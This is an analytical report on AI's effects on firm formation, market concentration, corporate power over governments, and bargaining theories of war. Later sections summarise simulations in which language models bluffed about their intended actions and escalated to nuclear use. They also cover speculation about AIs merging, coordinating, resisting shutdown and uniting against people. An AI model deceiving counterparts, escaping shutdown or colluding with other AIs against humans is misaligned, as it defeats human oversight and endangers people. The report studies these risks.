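Researchers also disagree about whether data favors the largest companies. Hadfield and Koh think a company's agents could generate training data as they work, and the company could copy each improvement to all of them, so the largest producer would keep getting better. But *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's study of competition, found that the powerful data feedback loops that worried regulators of search engines and social media seem largely absent in generative AI. The advantage of scale is clearer in computing power, most of which belongs to a few companies.

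### New companies and how many people they employ

Americans filed 534,947 business applications in September 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* (2026). The bureau expects only 29,022 of these, about 5%, to become employers within a year. Most of the others will have no staff or never open.

Fewer founders now plan to hire. The U.S. Census Bureau (2025) counted 38,327 business applications with planned wages in November 2025, while its *Business Formation Statistics, June 2026* (2026) counted 35,695, although total applications hardly differed. Two months make a weak comparison, but a longer series also shows a decline. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) compares 19 sectors between October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and March 2026. Its estimates imply that in a sector with an AI exposure score of zero, which is about average,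 applications rose by 13% while those with planned wages fell by 28%.

Each additional point of AI exposure added about 15 percentage points to the growth in applications. Applications grew by 46% in professional services, a highly exposed sector, but by only 7% in finance, the most exposed. When Gallacher divided the economy into 83 smaller industries, the link disappeared unless he gave the larger ones more weight. Solo businesses had also been growing since 2008, and Smith attributes part of that to changes in tax and health insurance. AI probably contributed to the recent surge, but these figures cannot show how much.

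The most detailed evidence comes from *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026), which compares American industries with high and low exposure to generative AI, before and after its release. Exposed industries gained about 20% more new companies than the others. Startups in exposed industries had nearly 25% fewer employees at the end of their first year, or about one person fewer, since the average startup had 4.6. They also employed people in a narrower range of occupations, as the French companies did after getting broadband.

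Other estimates of the fall in size vary widely. *Leaner Startups, More Founders*, by the payroll software company Gusto, found that startups founded in 2024 in industries that use AI had about 6% fewer employees after a year than those founded in 2023. The comparison covers only one year's change, and Gusto's customers have staff to pay, so it may miss the solo founders who account for much of the shift.

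Bena and colleagues also found that employment in companies less than two years old rose by 7.4% in exposed industries relative to the others, because the increase in the number of these companies outweighed their smaller size. This is consistent with the fall in planned hiring, since exposed industries can gain relative to the others even if both decline. Gallacher estimates that even the most exposed sectors had slightly fewer applications with planned wages than in 2022. Employment in older companies did not differ significantly, so there is no sign yet that new companies are displacing them.

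Nobody can yet tell whether these new companies will fail sooner. About half of new employers in the United States have historically closed within five years, and companies founded after ChatGPT's release will not reach that age before 2027. A rise in closures would not by itself show that companies are failing sooner. If 20% more companies open and the same share fail, closures also rise by 20%. Researchers will have to compare companies of the same age. They will also have to choose their data carefully, because *New U.S. Business Establishments* (2026) finds that two official counts of American workplaces differed by about 1.6 million in 2023.

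### Large companies and the market for AI

Large companies have adopted AI more often than small ones. About 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 17% to 20% of all businesses, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. In information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% of very large firms use it, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. But 57% of all adopters use it in three or fewer parts of the business, so adoption does not mean that AI has reorganised the company. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the largest listed American companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT's business version, but that bigger adopters used it less per employee.

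Companies that sell AI have grown very fast. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 47% in three months, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. At that rate, it would earn about $68 billion a year, or $6.8 million per employee if it had 10,000 employees, a number chosen only for illustration. Epoch AI describes revenue per employee at both OpenAI and Anthropic as remarkably high, but notes that the measure varies greatly between industries and that the available staff counts are out of date.

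High revenue per employee does not prove that each employee produces more, because outsourcing also raises the figure. AI companies buy most of their computing power from other companies, and Medvi's revenue includes sales of drugs that others made. The figure also depends on accounting methods. Epoch AI points out that when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, while OpenAI records only the part it receives.

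Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the market for the strongest models. In late 2025, every other company devoted mainly to developing models was earning less than $1 billion a year. *Contested Ground* found less concentration among companies that build products on top of these models, and business customers often use several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Two sellers can still compete fiercely, so OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share does not by itself show that customers pay too much.

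### Satellites, clouds and private armies

Some companies now provide services that governments depend on to use force. SpaceX's Starlink satellites kept Ukrainian units connected after Russia invaded in 2022. That September, Elon Musk refused an urgent request to extend the service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. A businessman's decision, made without a vote or treaty, limited what an army could do. In 2023 the Pentagon signed a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which made at least part of the arrangement formal.

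*Eroding Sovereignty in the Age of "War as a Service"*, by Barrett-Taylor and Ford, describes a similar dependence on cloud companies. Armies used to own the systems they ordered but now rent computing power, data storage and AI models, so a lapsed licence or a failed server can stop a military tool from working. Barrett-Taylor and Ford argue that a government can dismiss a mercenary but cannot easily replace a cloud provider that supports everything from tax collection to fighting. They give no figures for how long switching providers would take.

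A supplier can also cut off an army deliberately. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after journalists reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. By contrast, cloud services made Ukraine better able to govern, though more dependent on foreign companies. In 2022 Amazon and Microsoft helped it copy government records to data centres abroad, so Russian missiles could no longer destroy the only copies.

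Private security predates advanced AI and does not depend on it. South Africa has far more active private guards than police officers, but the state licenses them, so its monopoly of force remains formally intact. Russia's Wagner Group, a private army with state funding, posed a more serious challenge when it marched towards Moscow in June 2023. Its leader died in a plane crash two months later, and the defence ministry took over much of the force. Wagner had thousands of armed men, which no AI company has, but it still did not survive as an independent force after a conflict with its own government.

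### The East India Company and what governments can compel

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) mentions the British East India Company as an earlier case of a business with the powers of a state. It began in 1600 as a trading company with a royal charter. After its army won the Battle of Plassey in 1757, it gained control of Bengal, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the province's taxes. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers and its own courts and officials.

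Parliament regained control slowly. The company needed a government loan, and in 1773 Parliament used the occasion to regulate it. A government board began supervising its political decisions in 1784. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army.

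The East India Company's independence came mainly from taxes in Bengal, which paid for its soldiers whether or not anyone wanted to buy its goods. Today's AI companies have no such income and rely on customers and investors who can leave. Distance also protected the East India Company from London's control, because a letter could take half a year to reach Calcutta. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off its most advanced models after the American export order of June 2026.

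The comparison with the East India Company fits better from Bengal's point of view than from London's. The company was subject to Parliament but ruled millions of people in India. An American AI company may likewise have to obey the US government while having a great deal of power over a small government that runs its tax office on the company's models.

Singh and Reuel list many ways for governments to restrain AI companies. Governments can break up monopolies, impose fines, require safety tests, order companies to store data within the country, and restrict their access to chips or the electricity grid. The US president can also use the Defense Production Act to make companies put the government's orders first.

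Most of these powers work best when the company's headquarters, data centres or chip suppliers are in the government's territory. A government with none of these can fine the company or ban its products, but a ban also deprives its own offices of a service they need. Companies can also lobby against new rules or threaten to move. Singh and Reuel give the example of Singapore, where technology contributed 17.7% of national income in 2024, so even a well-run state has reason to take such a threat seriously.

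### Weak organisations or dependent ones

The largest companies in these data adopt AI more often than small firms, own most of the computing power and sell the models that others use, so "weak organisations" does not describe them. If companies in general were becoming weaker relative to individuals, older firms should be shrinking as solo founders took their customers, but Bena and colleagues found no significant change in employment at older firms. So far, the evidence fits Smith's forecast of a huge number of solo businesses alongside a few giant companies better than it fits the weakening hypothesis.

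Many of the newcomers are legally independent but rely in practice on other companies' AI models. Bena and colleagues examined startups whose products are built on AI and judged that 44% depended heavily on outside models, 51% combined them with substantial work of their own, and 5% needed them little. If one large supplier changed its prices or terms of access, it could therefore damage thousands of small companies at once.

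Companies that use the same AI model can also all make the same mistake. Human accountants make different errors, which partly cancel out across an economy, but an error by a shared AI accountant may appear in a thousand companies' tax returns. Hadfield and Koh compare this to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off American shares in 15 minutes. Share prices recovered most of the loss the same day, but a government might need months to correct a thousand tax returns, especially if its own auditors relied on the same model and did not notice the error.

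## Bargaining, commitment and the chance that disputes become wars

Governments, unlike companies in a contract dispute, have no court above them that can make the loser pay. Most of their disputes still end without a war, because fighting would bring both sides losses that a deal would avoid. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why such deals sometimes fail. His answers help in judging whether AI will make wars rarer, since AI may remove some obstacles to a deal and add others.

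### The deal that should exist

Suppose two governments dispute a territory worth 100. The stronger one would win a war with a probability of 60%, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. The stronger government can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Both therefore do better than war under any split that gives the stronger side between 50 and 70. In general, its share must lie between

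W − c₁ and W + c₂

where W is the prize multiplied by the stronger side's chance of winning, and c₁ and c₂ are the two sides' costs. The width of this bargaining range is the sum of the costs, here 20.

A change in who is likely to win therefore does not have to cause a war. If AI raised the stronger side's chance to 80%, the range would move to between 70 and 90, and the weaker side would have to concede more. Cheaper fighting would instead narrow the range. If the stronger side's chance stayed at 60% but both armies replaced soldiers with drones and the cost of war fell to 2 each, only splits between 58 and 62 would leave both sides better off than fighting. A deal would still exist, but the two sides could miss it through a small misjudgement.

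The result assumes that leaders do not enjoy taking risks, that they can divide what they are fighting over, and that they take the costs of war into account. Fearon sets aside leaders who are irrational, or who collect the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the damage. AI could make the second kind more common, because a ruler whose army consists of machines answers to fewer bereaved families. The result also assumes that each side will honour the deal. In Gennaioli and Voth's model, the sides cannot count on this, which is why the poorer ruler sometimes attacks.

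Fearon gives three reasons why even careful leaders might fail to reach a deal. They may hide how strong or determined they are, they may be unable to trust each other's promises, or what they are disputing may be impossible to divide. He finds the last reason the least convincing.

### Hidden strength and bluffing

If both sides are optimistic enough about winning a war, no split of what they are disputing will satisfy them. Suppose the stronger government puts its chance of winning at 60% and the weaker one puts its own at 65%. If each expects losses from fighting equal to 10% of what is at stake, they will insist on at least 50% and 55%, which add up to more than 100%. Their true chances cannot total 125%, so at least one of them is wrong, and in principle each could correct the other by showing its evidence. But each also gets a better deal by seeming stronger than it is, so rivals discount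 each other's claims.

Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about the Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But it could not prove this without revealing how it planned to fight, which would have made victory less likely. Ten years later, Germany's foreign secretary dismissed Russia's warnings in advance, writing that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

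A government that is merely unsure of its rival's costs may also have good reason to risk a war. In the example, suppose the stronger side thinks there is an 80% chance that war would cost its rival 10 and a 20% chance that it would cost only 2. It can safely demand 62, which either kind of rival would accept. If it demands 70, it has an 80% chance of getting 70 and a 20% chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 66. Because 66 is more than 62, the government accepts a 20% risk of a war that neither side wants.

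Better intelligence would remove that risk. Software that compared satellite images, supply records and intercepted messages might let the government work out which rival it faced and adjust its demand. AI might also reduce honest disagreement if the two general staffs ran similar models on similar data. Fearon suspects that conflicting estimates may arise more from analysts reaching different conclusions from the same facts than from military secrets. He knows of no clear case in which an opponent's refusal to back down made leaders think their own chances of winning had fallen.

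However, AI also makes military strength harder to judge. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that a test score does not translate into a chance of victory, that AI systems can behave unpredictably in new surroundings, and that there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Goldstein writes about war between AI systems and people, but two governments with AI weapons would face much the same difficulty. Governments also face Japan's problem of 1904 in cyberwarfare. A government could prove that it can switch off its rival's radar by naming the software flaw it would use, but the rival would then fix it.

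Learning the truth does not always prevent a war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observes that Britain became more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, and went to war because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Hidden information also does not explain long civil wars well, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Better estimates would probably prevent some new wars but do less to end wars that have already lasted years.

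Some uncertainty may remain however good the software is. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute became a war is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, an excellent forecasting system could identify dangerous disputes but could not predict which would end in fighting.

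### Promises that a stronger rival would break

Two governments may agree about their strength and still go to war if that strength is about to change. Suppose the territory is worth 100 in each of two periods, and a war in the first period would settle who holds it in both. The declining government would win with probability 0.9 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. Each side again loses 10 by fighting.

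| Outcome | What the declining side can expect |
|---|---|
| War now | 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 |
| Peace, and the rising side dictates terms tomorrow | 100 + 10 = 110 |
| Peace, and the declining side gets the best possible terms tomorrow | 100 + 30 = 130 |
| A deal that somebody can enforce | Between 170 and 190 |

The two rows for peace assume that the rising side gives up everything today. Tomorrow the declining side could expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war, so it would have to accept any offer above that. The rising side could expect 70 from fighting, so it would offer at most 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to the declining side, which is less than it expects from war today, so it attacks.

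War is still wasteful. The rising side expects only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 from it, so both sides would prefer a deal that gave the declining side 100 today and 80 tomorrow. But tomorrow the rising side would get only 20 from that deal and could expect 70 by fighting, so it would break its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one cannot be trusted to keep it. The declining side attacks even if it does not fear invasion, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival was stronger.

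Fearon sees some of this reasoning in Germany in 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press its interests in the Balkans and destabilise their ally Austria-Hungary, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

The size and speed of a shift in power both affect whether it leads to war. If the declining side's chance of winning fell from 0.9 to no lower than 0.8, peace would be worth at least as much to it as war. If that chance fell below 0.6, no terms could keep the peace without an enforcer. Powell finds large, rapid shifts in power behind several apparently different kinds of war. When a decline takes many years, the rising side can often make up for each small loss with a small concession, but a sudden decline of the same size may require a larger concession than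 the rising side can make.

### Preventive war over AI

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to cause rapid shifts in power. Developers can improve models predictably by using more data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help build their successors. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead might attack the rival's data centres first, as Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The largest AI data centres are few, expensive and hard to hide, which makes them more practical targets than most software.

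No measurements show that a lead in AI could change a government's chance of winning a war from 0.1 to 0.8, or anything close to it. Leads in AI have been short, and a government that expects to catch up within months has less reason to fight. In the example, if each side's losses from fighting exceeded 80, the declining government would prefer peace even if it expected to get nothing tomorrow. An open attack on a nuclear power could easily bring the attacker losses that large. Sabotage and cyberattacks bring the attacker far smaller losses, so they are more plausible ways to slow a rival down, although the rival might retaliate with something larger. Nuclear deterrence would also be less reassuring if a government believed that its rival's future AI could find and disable its missiles.

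AI might also give an advantage to whichever side strikes first. Suppose a government would win 75% of the time if it attacked by surprise but 50% if its rival did. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, the government can expect 65 from striking first and its rival can expect 40. These add up to more than 100, so no split of the prize would keep both at peace. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but cannot promise not to shoot each other in the back. Smuggled drones and cyberattacks on air defences might create advantages of this size. But Fearon points out that European governments had lived at peace for years with the weapons they used in 1914. He thinks the advantage of striking first usually makes other disputes harder to settle and seldom starts a war alone.

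AI could help governments detect hidden breaches of an agreement, but detection would not have saved the deal in the power-shift example. The rising side could break that deal openly, and the declining side would still have only a 20% chance of winning.

A more promising remedy is to limit the shift in power. In older European diplomacy, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make similar gains, which Fearon interprets as a way to avoid provoking a preventive attack. The equivalent for AI might be shared access to the best models or a joint limit on computing power. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities for a similar reason. These agreements would need monitoring, because a government that secretly exceeded the limit could create the shift its rival feared.

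But a concession can change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war. A government that handed over advanced chips to settle a dispute would have the same worry, since the chips would strengthen its rival in the next dispute.

### Indivisible stakes and larger negotiations

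Fearon argues that even when a dispute seems to allow no compromise, such as which of two princes should inherit a throne, governments can usually add money or concessions on other matters, or take turns. They could even draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. In the original example, a lottery that gave the stronger side a 60% chance of the whole territory would be worth 60 to it and 40 to its rival, which is 10 more than each would get from a war.

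Powell argues that the real difficulty is again commitment. The loser of the draw would still have an army and the same chance of winning as before, so it would be tempted to fight anyway. AI could suggest packages of concessions that human diplomats had missed and run a draw that both sides considered fair, but it could not make the loser accept the result. Two governments could jointly own the most advanced AI system if each trusted the other not to copy it and leave, even though sole control of it may look like an indivisible prize.

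Negotiations also become harder as the number of armed groups grows. If each group independently has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, two groups will both accept it about 90% of the time, but ten groups will all accept it only about 60% of the time. Language software and automated summaries can help, because one mediator cannot read hundreds of proposals or speak every group's language. Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics & Peace's website, reports that the United Nations has used AI tools for peace work in countries including Libya, Yemen and Iraq. One platform can process hundreds of submissions from local communities at once. Investment in the most advanced military AI is between a thousand and ten thousand times larger than investment in such tools.

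The website's best figure comes from Taiwan, where the government acted on 80% of the issues that people debated through a platform called Polis between 2015 and 2018. Taiwan's government could carry out what it decided, whereas militias that reach an agreement still need someone to enforce it.

### The case for very cheap coordination

Bargaining could change more fundamentally if AI systems negotiated on their own behalf. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai suggests that they could merge. If each AI had a utility function, a rule that ranks outcomes by preference, two AIs could combine their functions and hand their resources to a single successor that acted on the combined function.

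Two AIs could solve the power-shift problem by merging before the shift occurred. The merged system would weight each AI's goals by its strength at the time of the merger, and neither original AI would remain to break the deal later. But each AI would first have to verify the other's goals, and Goldstein notes that researchers have little insight into how today's systems pursue their goals. Each AI would also have an incentive to exaggerate what it wanted before the merger to get a larger share.

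Dai also saw risks in easy coordination among AIs. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that people might live safely among much more capable machines if the machines kept peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need those laws. An AI that lets people shut it down may also be unable to merge with one that does not, so the safer system would miss out on the benefits of coordination.

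Séb Krier, who co-wrote *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, made a more modest proposal in 2025 called "Coasean bargaining at scale". People would keep their separate interests and AI agents would negotiate for them, as in the earlier example of a factory that settles a noise dispute with its neighbours.

That could settle many disputes inside a country where courts enforce contracts. Whether it would prevent wars is less clear, because high transaction costs are not among Fearon's three reasons for them. Governments can already afford diplomats, and a few more weeks of negotiation cost almost nothing compared with an invasion. They fail to agree because they bluff or cannot trust each other, and a cheaper negotiator solves neither problem. The proposal would be more useful where many small groups have never managed to negotiate.

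### Why capable agents may still fail to agree

AI systems that are aligned, meaning that they do what their developers or owners want, can still represent owners who want different things. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that bargaining between such systems could fail catastrophically, even if they were highly intelligent.

Suppose AI agents negotiate over the territory in the first example, and each can bind itself permanently to a minimum demand. The stronger side's agent commits to accept no less than 65 at the same moment as the weaker side's agent commits to accept no less than 45. Either demand alone would leave the other side 5 better off than in a war, but together they come to 110. Neither agent can back down, so the two sides fight. Although binding promises are valuable for holding a rising power to a deal, they are dangerous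 when each side uses one to force the other to give in.

The Center on Long-Term Risk concludes that developers cannot safely leave the problem to the AI systems. It thinks developers are better placed to solve it in advance, either by making their systems compatible or by building one system together. Both solutions require competing companies or countries to cooperate, and the Center does not claim that they will.

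Rivals who do fight may also fail to agree on limits. Goldstein describes a simple game in which each side chooses limited or total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and its enemy gets 0.3. A side should therefore fight a limited war only if it thinks its enemy will more likely than not do the same. People have often built that confidence with obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. An AI system fighting for itself might have no cities or civilians, so fewer of these boundaries would apply to both sides. Governments that fight each other with robots would still have cities and civilians, so the danger is less severe for them.

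### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models provide some evidence of how AI negotiators and advisers behave. In 2022, an AI system played at a human level in the board game Diplomacy, which requires players to form alliances that nobody enforces. Kenneth Payne of King's College London and a colleague ran a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Across nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models continued to cooperate even when they did badly as a result. A government that compared negotiating agents this way might be tempted to choose the most ruthless one.

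In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the crisis and predicted the other's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

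| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it threatened strategic nuclear attack or went further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once by deliberate choice and twice because a simulated accident made an already extreme action worse. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent reduced its aggression only 25% of the time.

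The models also bluffed without being told to. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but as the crisis escalated it usually went further than it had announced. Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost every game against another model, but with one approaching, it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won most of its games. A test without deadlines would therefore have made it look much safer than it was.

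The rules of the game probably explain part of these results. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, and the two could not sign a deal that spared them both the damage of fighting. The game therefore largely lacked Fearon's bargaining range, and a model that conceded ground was losing. But the rules did not fully determine how the models played. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, even though one was slowly losing territory.

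Models showed more restraint in a larger experiment that had no winner. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and some of the wording and asking each question five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini was the most likely to recommend using nuclear weapons, but did so in only 1.9% of its answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

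These percentages are not directly comparable with Payne's, which are shares of whole games. A low rate per answer can become a high risk over a long crisis. For example, a model with a 10% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, independent of its other turns, would do so at least once in about four out of five 16-turn games.

The advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. A minister who asks a model only once may therefore mistake a chance result for a considered judgement.

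Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models but little evidence of how people would behave. They suggest that models escalate partly because of the text they were trained on. Public writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve, while officials voice many of their doubts in private. In one earlier comparison, which Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts. There is no real nuclear war to compare either group's behavior with, and newer models have replaced the three that Payne tested.

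Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The experiments are therefore most relevant to the advice those people receive. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* similarly argues that AI will mainly influence how leaders think about escalation and bargaining. An AI adviser that never suggests a concession could keep a leader from considering a deal both sides would have accepted.

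### United groups and new enemies

A group that was too divided to start a conflict may start one once its members can agree. Suppose a government has 10 units of strength and five militias have 2 each. In Tullock's simple contest, a single militia that rebels has about a 17% chance of winning. If the prize is worth 100 and a rebellion costs 20, the militia can expect to lose about 3, so it does not rebel. If AI agents help all five militias pool their weapons and agree on how to share the gains, their chance rises to 50%. Even if the joint rebellion costs them 40 in total, they can expect to gain 10.

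The government could still avoid a war by offering the new alliance a better deal, but it now has to reach and keep a bargain that it didn't need before. The alliance also shifts power suddenly towards the militias. If they need a month to unite, the government has a month to attack them one at a time, and it may not trust their promise to remain moderate once united. Faster coordination among rebels could therefore produce the kind of preventive war that Fearon describes between states.

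Better mobile phone coverage was associated with more organised violence in Africa but fewer insurgent attacks in Iraq, which suggests that the danger is real but not inevitable. On a much larger scale, European states that had brought order to their own territories fielded increasingly large armies against each other.

AI systems could unite against people in a similar way. Goldstein imagines them first going on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pooling money, protecting one another and eventually collecting taxes from other AIs. This is speculation, and no AI systems have organised themselves this way. Dai's mergers would make uniting easier, because AIs that could merge to avoid fighting each other could also act against people as a single opponent.

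A government can reduce the risk of war by recognising a new coalition early and negotiating with it before either side prepares to fight. But the coalition must first reveal itself, and if it does so before it is ready, the army learns whom to attack.
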